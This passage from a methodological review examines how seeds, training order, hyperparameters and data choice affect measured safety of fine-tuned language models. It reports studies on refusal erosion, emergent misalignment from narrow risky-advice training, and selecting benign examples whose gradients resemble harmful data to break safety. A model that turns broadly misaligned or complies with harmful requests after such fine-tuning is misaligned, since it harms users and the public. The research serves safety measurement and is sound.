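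Jordan found two exceptions to the pattern, both relevant to fine-tuned chat models. One is unstable fine-tuning. Over 1,000 runs of BERT on the paraphrase task, the smaller model had a standard deviation on the test set of 0.80 points before the correction and 0.21 after it. The larger model, which Dodge and colleagues had used, had 2.24 before and 2.08 after. About 86% of the larger model's variance was real, compared with 7% of the smaller model's. Choosing the best of many seeds would therefore have helped the larger model on new examples but hardly the smaller one.

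The other exception concerns test data that differ from the training data. For classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, the corrected standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Jordan does not determine why. The speech models followed the same pattern. Across six seeds, their error rates spanned 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings similar to the training data and 8.57 on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The seed with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings had the highest on Common Voice.

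Ginjala and colleagues also showed that such differences were not just due to chance in a small test set. When they enlarged their set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the standard deviation of their fairness ratio across seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219. It should have fallen by about half if the spread had come mainly from the choice of recordings.

A safety test after harmless fine-tuning is a strong case of this second exception because the training data contain no harmful requests. Real differences between seeds are therefore more likely than in ordinary accuracy tests. The results of Fraser and colleagues weakly support this. For their most variable recipe, the earlier estimate subtracted the binomial variance, which is also an upper limit for Jordan's second term. If the estimate of the total is right, the remaining standard deviation of roughly 1 to 3 points would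 therefore be a real difference between runs.

Jordan's correction also assumes that the questions are a random sample from a larger population. SORRY-Bench instead has the same number of requests in every category, so the result applies to requests with that mixture, which may differ from what users ask. A run that starts helping with one kind of fraud may also help with other kinds, so its responses may not be independent.

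Differences that disappear on average can still matter for safety. Two models may each fulfil 20% of harmful requests, but not the same ones. A developer comparing recipes would consider them equally safe, but an attacker who needs only one dangerous answer cares more about which requests each model fulfils than about the average.

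## Safety data first or last

Developers choose the order of training stages, such as whether safety data comes before or after other material, but the order of shuffled examples is usually random. Papers often use "order effects" for the results of both, although the two need different statistics.

Stage order is a fixed effect with a few named levels, two for two stages and six for three. Another team can adopt the better sequence and expect the same average benefit. Shuffle order remains a random effect. For stage order s and shuffle i, a simple model is

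yₛᵢ = μ + Sₛ + Oᵢ + (SO)ₛᵢ + eₛᵢ.

The effect of stage order is the difference in mean safety between the two sequences, S₁ − S₂, and its sign shows which sequence is safer, while the effect of shuffle order is measured as a variance. When a study has only one training run per sequence, the difference it reports combines the effect of stage order with one random draw of everything else that varies between runs.

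*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) fine-tuned five models on mixtures of helpful answers and refusals, with the training files arranged in four ways: helpful answers first, refusals first, alternating and random. The random arrangement was best in 4 of 15 comparisons, about as often as chance would predict. The paper reports a null result and makes no causal claim. However, the training program reshuffled the examples by default, so the models did not necessarily see them in the intended order. The experiment may largely have compared one shuffle with another, in which case it provides little evidence about the effect of stage order.

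The same team also used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. One Llama run labelled "benign-first" refused 29.5% of harmless requests, while the run labelled "harmful-first" refused 74.8%. When the team repeated its selected supervised recipes with three seeds, the standard deviations were at most 1.1 points. The 45-point gap looks far too large for noise of that size, but those repeats did not use DPO. The actual order of the data in the two runs is also unknown, so Zbib and colleagues rightly decline to attribute the gap to order.

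Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks (code, German summaries and science questions) in all six possible orders. After every order, both models were more likely to fulfil harmful requests than before, and much of the variation depended on which task came last. They repeated only one order with other seeds, so comparing the orders requires assuming that the other five vary as much between seeds.

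### Safety text at the end of pretraining

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) provides the clearest test of placing safety data first or last. The test covers a late part of pretraining, when a model is still learning from ordinary text and is not yet a chat assistant. The researchers took OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, after 49 billion tokens of training and continued training it in two separate branches. One branch received 500 million tokens of safety text followed by 500 million tokens of filtered web text, and the other received them in the opposite order.

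Both branches then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, followed by the same DPO on general-purpose preference data. *Refusal erosion* is the refusal rate after supervised fine-tuning minus the rate after DPO, in percentage points.

| Test of harmful requests | Erosion, safety last | Erosion, safety first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
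| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 | 19.0 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 34.8 | 50.7 | 15.9 |

Each figure is a mean over three seeds. Lu and colleagues give no numerical standard deviations for these two branches. For their main branches, which had only safety text or only web text in the final window, the standard deviations on the three tests ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 points. If the standard deviation for these two branches is also 1.5 points, the difference between two three-seed means has a standard error of 1.2 points, and the smallest gap is eight times that error.

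This comparison leaves out one source of variation. The three seeds changed the supervised fine-tuning, the DPO and the evaluation, but not the continued pretraining, which is where the two sequences differed. The seeds are therefore nested in a single pretraining run for each sequence, and the mean of a branch has variance

V(pretraining run) + V(later stages)/3.

The published spread measures only the second term. The average gap of 15 points would lie within 1.96 standard errors of zero only if the standard deviation across pretraining runs were at least 5.4 points.

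Another of the team's experiments suggests they vary less than this. The main safety branch went through its safety corpus 2.3 times to reach 500 million tokens. The team trained a second version on one pass of 219 million tokens, and its erosion differed from the first version's by at most 2.1 points on any test. One pair is weak evidence, but it makes a real effect of the safety data's position the more likely explanation.

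A remaining weakness is that the refusal rate has less room to fall if it is already lower after supervised fine-tuning. The safety-only and web-only branches started at similar rates, 88.2% and 89.5%, but the paper does not give starting rates for the two sequences.

Both sequences contained the same text, so the amount of safety data cannot explain the gap. The single-pass version supports this, because it gave nearly the same protection with less than half the tokens. The amount does matter when it is very small, since a final window of 50 million tokens still had a clear effect but one of 5 million had almost none. AdamW's momentum can't explain the advantage of putting safety data last either, because momentum fades within tens of steps and the advantage survived an entire stage of supervised fine-tuning.

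The result may not apply to fully trained models. Compared with web text, a final window of safety text reduced erosion by 9.1 points when the model had seen 49 billion tokens, but by only about 0.5 points when it had seen 4 trillion. The safety text mainly protected a general tendency to refuse. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the answers were.

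### Equal safety scores, different histories

After supervised fine-tuning, the safety-only and web-only branches differed by about a point in refusals, and the gap appeared during DPO. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar delayed difference in three sizes of Qwen1.5, an open chat model. One copy of each model went straight to safety training, while the other was trained on unsafe answers first and then received the same safety training. Afterwards, both copies fulfilled fewer than 0.5% of the 320 requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test.

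The team then gave both copies the same further unsafe training and measured how quickly they stopped refusing. The next table shows harmfulness rates at the first measurement, with standard deviations over three runs. The gap is adjusted for the small differences in starting rates.

| Model size (parameters) | Safety training only | Earlier unsafe training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 18.5% ± 1.7 | 25.4% ± 1.9 | 6.7 |
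| 4 billion | 32.9% ± 2.7 | 44.8% ± 1.3 | 12.1 |
| 7 billion | 43.3% ± 7.2 | 47.3% ± 7.9 | 4.1 |

If we treat the runs as independent, the gaps have standard errors of about 1.5, 1.7 and 6.2 points, so the effect is clear in the two smaller models and uncertain in the largest. The runs were paired, with the same examples in the same order on both paths, so the spread of the paired differences might be smaller, but the paper does not report it. By the final measurement the gap had shrunk to 0.5 points in the middle-sized model but was still 5.7 in the largest.

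This is evidence of *path dependence*, meaning that two models with the same safety score can respond differently to later training because of their earlier training. It is weaker evidence about stage order, because one path had an extra phase and the experiment never reversed the order of the stages. Some of the gap could come from extra training of any kind, and a third path that began with a harmless phase of the same length would show how much.

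### Two methods described as robust to order

Two papers on balancing safety and helpfulness report that training order hardly matters for their methods. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) restricts the weight changes of the second stage to directions that matter little for what the first stage taught. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes MORA, which rewrites training requests to combine a harmless and a harmful part in one request.

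Both studies trained a Llama-3 model twice, once with safety data before helpfulness data and once in the opposite order. The harmless rate is the share of safe responses to AdvBench, and the helpful rate is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference. The average score is the mean of the two rates. The figures for plain DPO come from Huang and colleagues.

| Method | Safety data | Harmless rate | Helpful rate | Average |
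|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrthAlign | First | 88.07 | 71.12 | 79.59 |
| OrthAlign | Last | 92.69 | 61.87 | 77.27 |
| MORA | First | 99.26 | 73.23 | 86.25 |
| MORA | Last | 99.79 | 64.38 | 82.09 |
| Plain DPO | First | 56.53 | 72.29 | 64.41 |
| Plain DPO | Last | 75.07 | 62.36 | 68.72 |

The OrthAlign paper first uses "reverse" for the sequence with helpfulness first, then attributes the score of 79.59 to "the reverse order". But its table lists 79.59 for the sequence with safety first, and the two rates in that row do average to 79.59. In the MORA paper, the text and table agree.

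Both papers call the averages "comparable" and conclude that their methods are robust to training order. Neither reports repeated runs for this test. Lin and colleagues ran another experiment five times per setting but published only the averages.

Without a measure of how much results vary between runs, we can't tell whether a gap is an effect or noise. OrthAlign's gap of 2.3 points would be significant at the usual 5% level if the standard deviation between runs, σ, were below 0.84 points, and MORA's gap of 4.2 points if it were below 1.5. In other safety experiments, Zbib and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.13 to 1.10 points across three seeds, which would make MORA's gap significant. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three recipes and found differences of up to 2.3 points in unsafe answers and 8 points in needless refusals. If runs varied that much, neither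 gap would be significant.

The averages also hide a trade-off, because each objective did better when its own data came last and the gains and losses cancel. Moving safety data from first to last lowered the helpful rate by 9.3 points with OrthAlign, 8.9 with MORA and 9.9 with plain DPO, and raised the harmless rate by 4.6, 0.5 and 18.5 points respectively. If the true drop in the helpful rate were the same for all three methods, the runs were independent and σ were 3 points, the three estimates would agree this closely less than 2% of the time. The drop is therefore probably real, although the methods may have shared some first-stage models, which would make the agreement weaker evidence. The order matters to a developer who cares more about safety than helpfulness, or the reverse.

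The DPO figures need some caution because Lin and colleagues report two different harmless rates for what appears to be the same safety-first baseline. Their main results list 66.53 instead of 56.53, with an identical helpful rate. If the higher figure is correct, safety first averages 69.41, which is 0.7 points above safety last instead of 4.3 points below.

Data from the first stage sometimes keep their influence. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models trained to refuse harmful requests and, in a separate stage, questions beyond their knowledge. Models that received safety training first still refused harmful requests at a high rate but lost general ability. Models that received it second kept that ability and showed both kinds of refusal, so the researchers chose this order. The earlier safety training may have survived because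 the later stage also taught a form of refusal. The effect of order probably depends on what the other stage teaches.

### A design that separates position from amount

A better experiment would compare several arrangements of the same total amount of training. In the table below, one unit is a fixed number of tokens.

| Arrangement | Safety data | Other data | Data seen last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other, then safety | 1 unit | 1 unit | Safety |
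| Safety, then other | 1 unit | 1 unit | Other |
| Both mixed throughout | 1 unit | 1 unit | Both |
| Other, then less safety | ½ unit | 1½ units | Safety |
| Other only | None | 2 units | Other |

The difference between the first two rows shows the effect of the safety data's position, with the amount held constant. Comparing the first row with the fourth shows the effect of the amount when safety data come last. Comparing the second with the fifth shows how much of the early safety training survives. The mixed arrangement tests whether training in separate stages has any advantage.

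The experimenter would train each arrangement with several shuffle seeds, keeping the same saved order within the safety examples and within the other examples wherever possible. The runs could then be compared in pairs, and the standard error of the position effect calculated from the spread of the paired differences. If σ is 3 points and pairing brings no benefit, then by the earlier formula the experimenter would need 9 runs of each arrangement to detect a gap of 4.2 points, and 27 to detect a gap of 2.3 points.

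The repeat runs have to start where the training orders diverge. If they start later, as in Lu and colleagues' pretraining experiment, they miss part of the variance. Each stage also needs the same learning-rate schedule whether it comes first or last, because a rate that declines over the whole run would give the last stage smaller steps.

The number of weight updates should match too. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed safety examples into each task, which raised the number of updates per stage from 936 to 1,032. To account for the extra updates, they added a control that used the same mixed batches but ignored the safety examples when computing the loss.

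Finally, the experimenter should test every model twice, once after its last stage and once after all the models have gone through the same extra harmless stage. In the OLMo experiment, testing only before DPO would have missed nearly all the difference between the safety and web branches.

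## Hyperparameters and the choice of training data

Like stage order, hyperparameters and the choice of training data can change a model's harmfulness rate by more than a new random seed does. But the size of the effect depends on which alternatives the experimenter tries, so a percentage of variance "due to hyperparameters" means little without a list of the settings tested.

### Eighty runs with four LoRA settings

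In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on five harmless datasets. The models were Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen with 4 and 8 billion. One dataset was a subset of Alpaca, and the other four had answers that a program could check: school mathematics (GSM8k), advanced science questions with written reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice school science (ARC) and true-or-false reading questions (BoolQ).

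For each model and dataset, the team tested all four combinations of LoRA rank (16 or 64) and adapted layers (all linear layers or only the attention query and value matrices). This gave 80 runs of five epochs each, or 400 checkpoints.

The safety test used 1,840 unsafe requests from four collections, including the 440 in SORRY-Bench. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, labeled whether each response was harmful. For the models trained on Alpaca, the team also used the SORRY-Bench judge, which labels whether a response complies with the request.

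The next table shows the harmfulness rate, according to Llama Guard, of the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the training task for each model and dataset. Each was chosen from 20 checkpoints (four settings with five epochs each).

| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| GSM8k | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
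| Science10k | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| ARC | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| BoolQ | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The smallest model became more harmful with every dataset. Qwen 4B started with by far the highest rate and became much safer with three of the four datasets. The two larger models changed by less than three points, except for Qwen 8B on ARC.

The high rates for ARC are misleading. The correct answer to an ARC question is a single letter, and some models learned to answer everything that way, including the safety test. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. BoolQ caused the same problem. When a Llama 8B model trained on BoolQ was asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, it replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard counted this as harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score. Perplexity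 measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and it is usually high for incoherent answers.

Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell, whereas in Fraser and colleagues' runs it stayed high or kept rising. The choice of judge may explain part of this difference, because Fraser's team measured compliance. A model can comply with an unsafe request by giving an answer that Llama Guard classifies as harmless. In several of the new Llama 1B experiments, harmfulness fell between the first and last epochs while compliance rose.

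The training settings also differed. Vishnubhotla's team used a learning rate of 0.0002, ten times the earlier one, and lowered it steadily during the run. The rate was still high when they saved their first checkpoint, so that checkpoint may differ from a model whose training was planned to end after one epoch.

The choice of benchmark could determine whether fine-tuning appeared to make a model safer or less safe. After Llama 8B was trained on GSM8k, a set of mathematics problems, its harmfulness rate was well below the original on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 requests selected for clearly harmful intent.

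### What the bands over settings contain

The graphs in this study show the mean over the four LoRA settings, with shaded bands of one standard deviation. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mention no repeated runs or seeds, so each setting appears to have had one run. The bands show the spread across settings, not across seeds as in studies that repeat one recipe several times.

If h₁ to h₄ are the true average rates for the four settings and h̄ is their mean, the expected square of the band's half-width is

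⅓ Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² + V(run) + V(test).

V(run) is the variance between runs of the same recipe, and V(test) is the measurement noise. If together they give a standard deviation of 3 points, the bands will extend about 3 points on each side even if rank and layers make no difference, so a wide band is not evidence that the settings matter. A narrow band suggests that none of the three terms is large, although four runs can easily produce one by chance.

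Misjudged answers can also widen the band of harmfulness rates across settings. As an invented example, suppose models trained with two of four settings answer in single letters, half of which the judge labels unsafe, while the other two models give ordinary answers with a harmfulness rate of 5%. The standard deviation across the four would be 26 points, even though no model had become more likely to help with a crime.

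The 80 runs could still show whether rank has a consistent effect. Half of them used rank 16 and half rank 64, with the same models, datasets and layers in both halves. If run scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of only 0.67 points. The standard error would be larger if the effect of rank varied between models or datasets, but the spread of the 20 separate differences would show this. This analysis needs the score of every run, which the published bands don't give.

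The team reduced the batch size from 16 to 8 or 4 when a run did not fit in memory. If this happened mostly with the larger adapters, some of the apparent effect of rank or layers would be due to batch size. The learning rate never changed, so the bands don't include its effect.

A few repeated runs would make the bands much easier to interpret. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) pools the variance between seeds from all conditions with more than one seed, then applies it to those with only one. Here, repeating one setting for each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset would add 20 runs to the original 80. If all the combinations had the same variance between runs, the 95% interval for their standard deviation would run from 0.77 to 1.44 times the estimate. Equal variance is a strong assumption, because the models differ so much in size and the datasets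 sometimes make the answers incoherent.

### When a hyperparameter is random

Hyperparameters are usually fixed factors, but a hyperparameter can be treated as a random factor when the question is about a whole range of settings. For example, a regulator might want to know how much safety varies among all the companies that fine-tune the same model, each with its own learning rate. The experimenter would then sample learning rates from the range those companies use.

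The learning rate shows why the range matters. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness rises to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005. Suppose a recipe behaves roughly this way, with the following true averages (invented numbers).

| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
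| Harmfulness rate | 6% | 8% | 16% | 22% | 22% |

Suppose also that seeds add a variance of 9 at every learning rate. The share of the variance due to learning rate then depends on which rates the experimenter includes. Below, the variance between rates is the mean squared distance of their results from the average result.

| Learning rates in the grid | Variance between rates | Share of total variance |
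|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 and 0.0002 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.00001 and 0.00002 | 1 | 10% |
| All five | 45.8 | 84% |
| 0.00001 and 0.0002 | 64 | 88% |

All four rows describe the same recipe, so two papers could both calculate correctly and still disagree, one reporting that the learning rate is irrelevant and the other that it dominates. A grid with only two rates also can't reveal the plateau. Treating the five rates as a random sample would mean dividing by four instead of five when calculating their variance, which gives a variance of 57.2 and a share of 86%. That share would still apply only to a population in which these five values are typical.

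Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, found this dependence in real data. They pretrained language models on a small amount of Arabic text mixed with English and varied the mixture, the learning rate and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For their largest model, they calculated how much of the variance in Arabic loss each factor explained within small regions of the grid. Around the best learning rate and weight decay, the mixture explained about 89% of the variance. Around the settings that had worked best for a smaller model, hyperparameters and interactions explained about half. The experiment did not measure safety, but the same problem arises whenever an analyst calculates shares from a grid.

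The search for good hyperparameters also adds random variation. To measure it, Bouthillier and colleagues repeated the search 20 times for each of three search methods, with up to 200 trials per search and all the training seeds fixed. One method was a grid search whose limits they shifted slightly each time, since the limits of an ordinary grid are arbitrary. On average, the search caused about as much variance in the final scores as initialisation did.

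Boquet and colleagues found that hyperparameters mattered far more than seeds for image classifiers that learn from a few examples, which seems to conflict with Bouthillier's result. But Boquet's team drew settings at random from wide ranges, including bad ones, while Bouthillier's team compared the winners of separate searches. Most searches avoid the bad settings, so the winners should differ less.

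### Tuning for the task first

Most developers choose hyperparameters for their effect on the intended task and check safety afterwards. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that safety studies should do the same, because comparisons at arbitrary settings are weak evidence about the models people would actually use. However, if each recipe is tuned this way, differences in safety between recipes can come partly from their different hyperparameters.

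Suppose a protective method lowers the harmfulness of the recipe in the invented table by four points at every learning rate. At a rate of 0.00002, the original recipe scores 8% and the protected one 4%. If the protected recipe learns more slowly and needs a rate of 0.00005 to reach its best task accuracy, the scores after tuning are 8% for the original and 12% for the protected version. The method reduces harm at any given learning rate, but a developer who adopts it and tunes for accuracy ends up with a less safe model. Both results are correct, so a paper has to state which one it reports.

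Tuning also adds variance that later repeats may not reveal. If learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.00005 are equally accurate, which one is chosen depends on chance in the validation scores. The original recipe's harmfulness would then be 8% or 16% with equal probability, which is a variance of 16, compared with 9 for the seeds. Someone who tunes once and trains ten seeds with the chosen rate will measure only the variance of 9, because all ten runs share the tuning decision, just as runs can share a shuffle order.

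Vishnubhotla and colleagues show how much the selection rule can matter by comparing ordinary LoRA with SafeLoRA, which modifies the adapter after training. SafeLoRA uses the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its unaligned base model to define directions related to safety. Where the trained update departs too far from these directions, SafeLoRA projects it back onto them.

For each of the 16 combinations of model and dataset with checkable answers, the team took the most accurate LoRA checkpoint. The safest SafeLoRA checkpoint had a lower harmfulness rate than the LoRA checkpoint in 15 cases, but the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint did in only 11, once by just 0.02 points. For Llama 8B on Science10k, the rate was 3.6% for LoRA, 3.3% for the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint and 6.7% for the most accurate one.

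The comparison with the safest checkpoint would favour SafeLoRA even if the method had no effect, because the lowest of 20 independent noisy scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations below their mean. With 1,840 requests and a rate near 3.5%, the binomial standard error is 0.43 points, so test noise alone could produce an advantage of up to about 0.8 points. Most of the 15 differences were larger, but the difference for Llama 8B on Science10k was only 0.3 points. The drop from 48.7% to 4.5% for Qwen 4B on ARC is also hard to interpret, because SafeLoRA also made the answers more coherent.

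Matching models on task performance doesn't remove the effect of the learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at several learning rates and compared them at the same fine-tuning loss. Models trained at higher rates had lost more of their earlier abilities. If safety behavior is lost in the same way, two models that perform equally well on the task could still differ in how often they refuse.

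Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, found such differences in safety itself. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and adjusted the learning rate, batch size and number of batches per update, training the slower settings for more epochs. The rate of unsafe answers fell from 16.0% to 4.6%, while scores on a test of general usefulness stayed similar. Longer training reduced unsafe answers from 15.6% to 8.6% at a learning rate of 0.00002, but at 0.00005 they stayed common however long training lasted. The judge counted an answer as safe if it contained a typical refusal phrase, so it could count incoherent text as harmful.

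Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and did not find it. They studied *emergent misalignment*, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice. They varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, then compared pairs of runs in which the better-aligned run had learned the task at least as well as the other. The largest gap in alignment among these pairs shrank steadily as they collected more answers per model. The largest gap among many pairs partly reflects noise, so a test with few answers per model can make some learning-rate schedules look safer by chance.

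One remedy is to tune every method for both safety and task performance. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) does this for general abilities, choosing settings by what the model learns and what it keeps. Another is to train each recipe at several learning rates and plot safety against task performance. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) shows that including several learning rates in the comparison can change the conclusion about whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. If safety is measured as a harmfulness rate, each point needs several seeds, because the best result may otherwise be due to luck. Testing two recipes at five learning rates with five seeds each takes 50 runs.

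### Seeds and settings compared directly

Few fine-tuning studies repeat seeds over enough hyperparameter settings to compare the effects of the two. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, did so for a related outcome, how much a fine-tuned model reveals of its training data. They used *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any single example can influence the trained model. The parameter ε sets this limit, with smaller values giving stronger protection. The training program enforces the limit by capping the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise to every update.

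The team fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on emails from the energy company Enron. They tried 23 combinations of batch size, number of updates and learning rate for the small model, each with four seeds, and 15 for the large one, each with three. For every value of ε, they adjusted the noise so that all combinations had the same formal guarantee. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in predicting new text.

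They then measured how well each model had memorised 13 pieces of text, such as names with phone numbers. The score is the length of the text divided by the length of the shortest prompt found to make the model produce it, so a higher score means worse privacy. The next table gives the standard deviations of this score. The seed's share of the variance was calculated from them for this report.

| Model | ε | Standard deviation, seeds | Standard deviation, settings | Seed's share of variance |
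|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 57% |
| Small | 2 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 35% |
| Small | 4 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 21% |
| Small | 8 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 18% |
| Large | 1 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Large | 2 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 25% |
| Large | 4 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 21% |
| Large | 8 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 24% |

Hu and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the variance from seeds is about half that from settings. But the numbers are standard deviations, and half the standard deviation is a quarter of the variance. The spread between settings also needs the same kind of correction as the translation results of Flores and colleagues, because it comes from averages over n seeds:

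V(settings) = (standard deviation, settings)² − (standard deviation, seeds)²/n.

For the large model at ε = 8, this is 0.336 − 0.096/3 = 0.304. The seed variance is 0.096, or 24% of the total of 0.400. These shares are probably slightly too low, because the published seed figures average standard deviations from only three or four runs, which underestimates the true spread. Correcting for this, assuming a normal distribution, would raise the shares by about three to five percentage points.

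The result doesn't transfer directly to refusals. In this study the seed also controls the noise added to protect privacy, and ordinary fine-tuning has no such noise. The seed variance includes some measurement noise too, because the search for the shortest prompt is random. The hyperparameter settings were mostly variations around one good combination, and excluding weak models narrowed them further. With a wider search, the seed would have accounted for a smaller share of the variance.

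The study also found that larger batches, more updates and higher learning rates all tended to increase memorisation, and that the learning rate had the strongest effect. Earlier guides recommend the same changes because they improve performance under a given privacy guarantee. Tuning for task performance therefore tends to make privacy worse, even though the formal guarantee stays the same.

### A different kind of data

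Data sampling changes which examples are drawn from a pool, while a change in *data content* replaces the pool itself, for example by swapping Alpaca for mathematics problems. The effect of sampling is random, but a developer can choose the safer kind of content because its effect is fixed.

The content of the training data can make a very large difference to safety. Kim, Kwak and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Dolly led to 16.0% unsafe answers and fine-tuning on Alpaca led to 18.5%. ORCA, another collection of instructions and answers, led to 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.2% with 50,000. Different random seeds could explain the gap between Dolly and Alpaca, but almost certainly not the gap between ORCA and the other two. Who wrote the answers also matters, since harmfulness was low after training on a model's own answers.

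Zhang and colleagues took chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website, and made two datasets with the same questions, one using the answers with the most upvotes and the other using those with the most downvotes. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. The difference is due to the answers, but the misalignment they share could come from the questions, the informal writing style or something else about the website.

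A content effect can also come from a property that the experimenter did not mean to change. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied whether emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. Using 6,000 financial questions, each with a safe and a risky answer, they trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky, then safe, then risky answers. Another sequence began and ended with safe answers. During training, the model repeatedly answered eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and a judge counted the coherent but misaligned answers.

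Training on risky advice quickly made the model misaligned. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to reverse this, and the model then stayed aligned even when trained on risky advice again. This would have been an important result about the order of training stages, because it would have suggested that correcting a misaligned model makes it resistant to further misalignment.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made their lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the corrected model again. This may be because longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so the same number of examples amounts to more training. The team used one model and reported no repeated seeds, so their results don't measure how much recovery varies between runs. More seeds would not have revealed that the datasets differed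 in more than safety, because every run would have had the same difference in length.

### Another draw from the same pool

The best-known evidence on data sampling comes from an older study, unrelated to safety, in which Bouthillier and colleagues examined five tasks in image recognition, language and biology. They drew new training sets by *bootstrapping*, which means picking examples at random from the full dataset and putting each one back before the next pick. They tested on the examples left out, about 37% on average. This resampling caused more variance than any other source. Initialisation generally caused less than half as much, about the same as shuffle order.

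However, each new draw changed the test set as well as the training set. On the three classification tasks, the binomial sampling error expected for a test set of that size was nearly as large as the whole spread. Most of the variance therefore probably came from which examples were in the test set, and the result doesn't establish that the choice of training examples matters more than the seed. A safety experiment can avoid this problem because its test requests are separate from the training data and can stay the same across draws.

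*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work by He and colleagues, who searched harmless data for the 100 examples whose gradients most resembled those of harmful training data. After fine-tuning on these examples, over 70% of attacks succeeded, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. This shows that examples from the same pool can have very different effects on safety, but this subset was chosen deliberately and is not typical of a random draw.

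The 57-point gap between selected and random examples allows a rough estimate of how much the success rate would vary between random draws. Suppose that the pool has 15,000 examples, about as many as Dolly, and that the success rate is the average of the examples' separate effects. If those effects follow a normal distribution and the search ranked them perfectly, the top 100 lie on average 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. The gap then implies a standard deviation of about 20 points between examples. The average of 100 random examples would vary by 20/√100, or 2 points, and the average of 5,000 by only 0.3. An imperfect ranking would make both figures larger. The calculation also ignores how examples interact and how sensitive training is to small changes, either of which could make a new draw act like a new seed.

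No safety study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have drawn the fine-tuning subset repeatedly and trained several seeds on each draw. Flores and colleagues used this design for translation, and it would work equally well with a harmfulness rate. An experimenter could divide the roughly 50,000 Alpaca examples into ten separate subsets of 5,000. Separate subsets are better than independent draws of 15,000, which would share about 30% of their examples and so vary less than completely new samples. Training three runs on each subset, with a new initialisation and shuffle order every time, takes 30 runs. If each model takes the same safety test once, the variance due to the draw is

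V(draw) = [MS(draw) − MS(runs within a draw)] / 3.

If the draw of training data contributes as much variance as the runs within a draw, this experiment would have about a 79% chance of detecting the draw's effect at the 5% level. If the draw contributes half as much variance as the runs, the chance falls to about 50%. Finding no significant effect would therefore not show that the draw is unimportant.

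In a comparison of two kinds of data, runs that share a subset cause the same problem as runs that share a shuffle order. Suppose that the random choice of subset contributes a variance of 4, and that runs on the same subset have a variance of 9, including test noise. With one subset of each kind and five seeds on each, the standard error of the difference appears to be 1.9 points, but for a comparison of the two kinds of data in general it is √(2 × (4 + 9/5)), or 3.4 points. Drawing a new subset for every seed reduces it to 2.3 points with the same ten runs, but the experimenter can then no longer tell how much of the spread comes from the choice of subset.

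## 150 models that separate pretraining data, pretraining run and post-training order

The runs in a fine-tuning study can all start from the same released model, just as they can share a subset of Alpaca or a shuffle order. That model is one outcome of a random pretraining process. If its developer had pretrained it again on the same text, the new model might have responded differently to the same safety training, and no number of extra fine-tuning seeds would reveal this.

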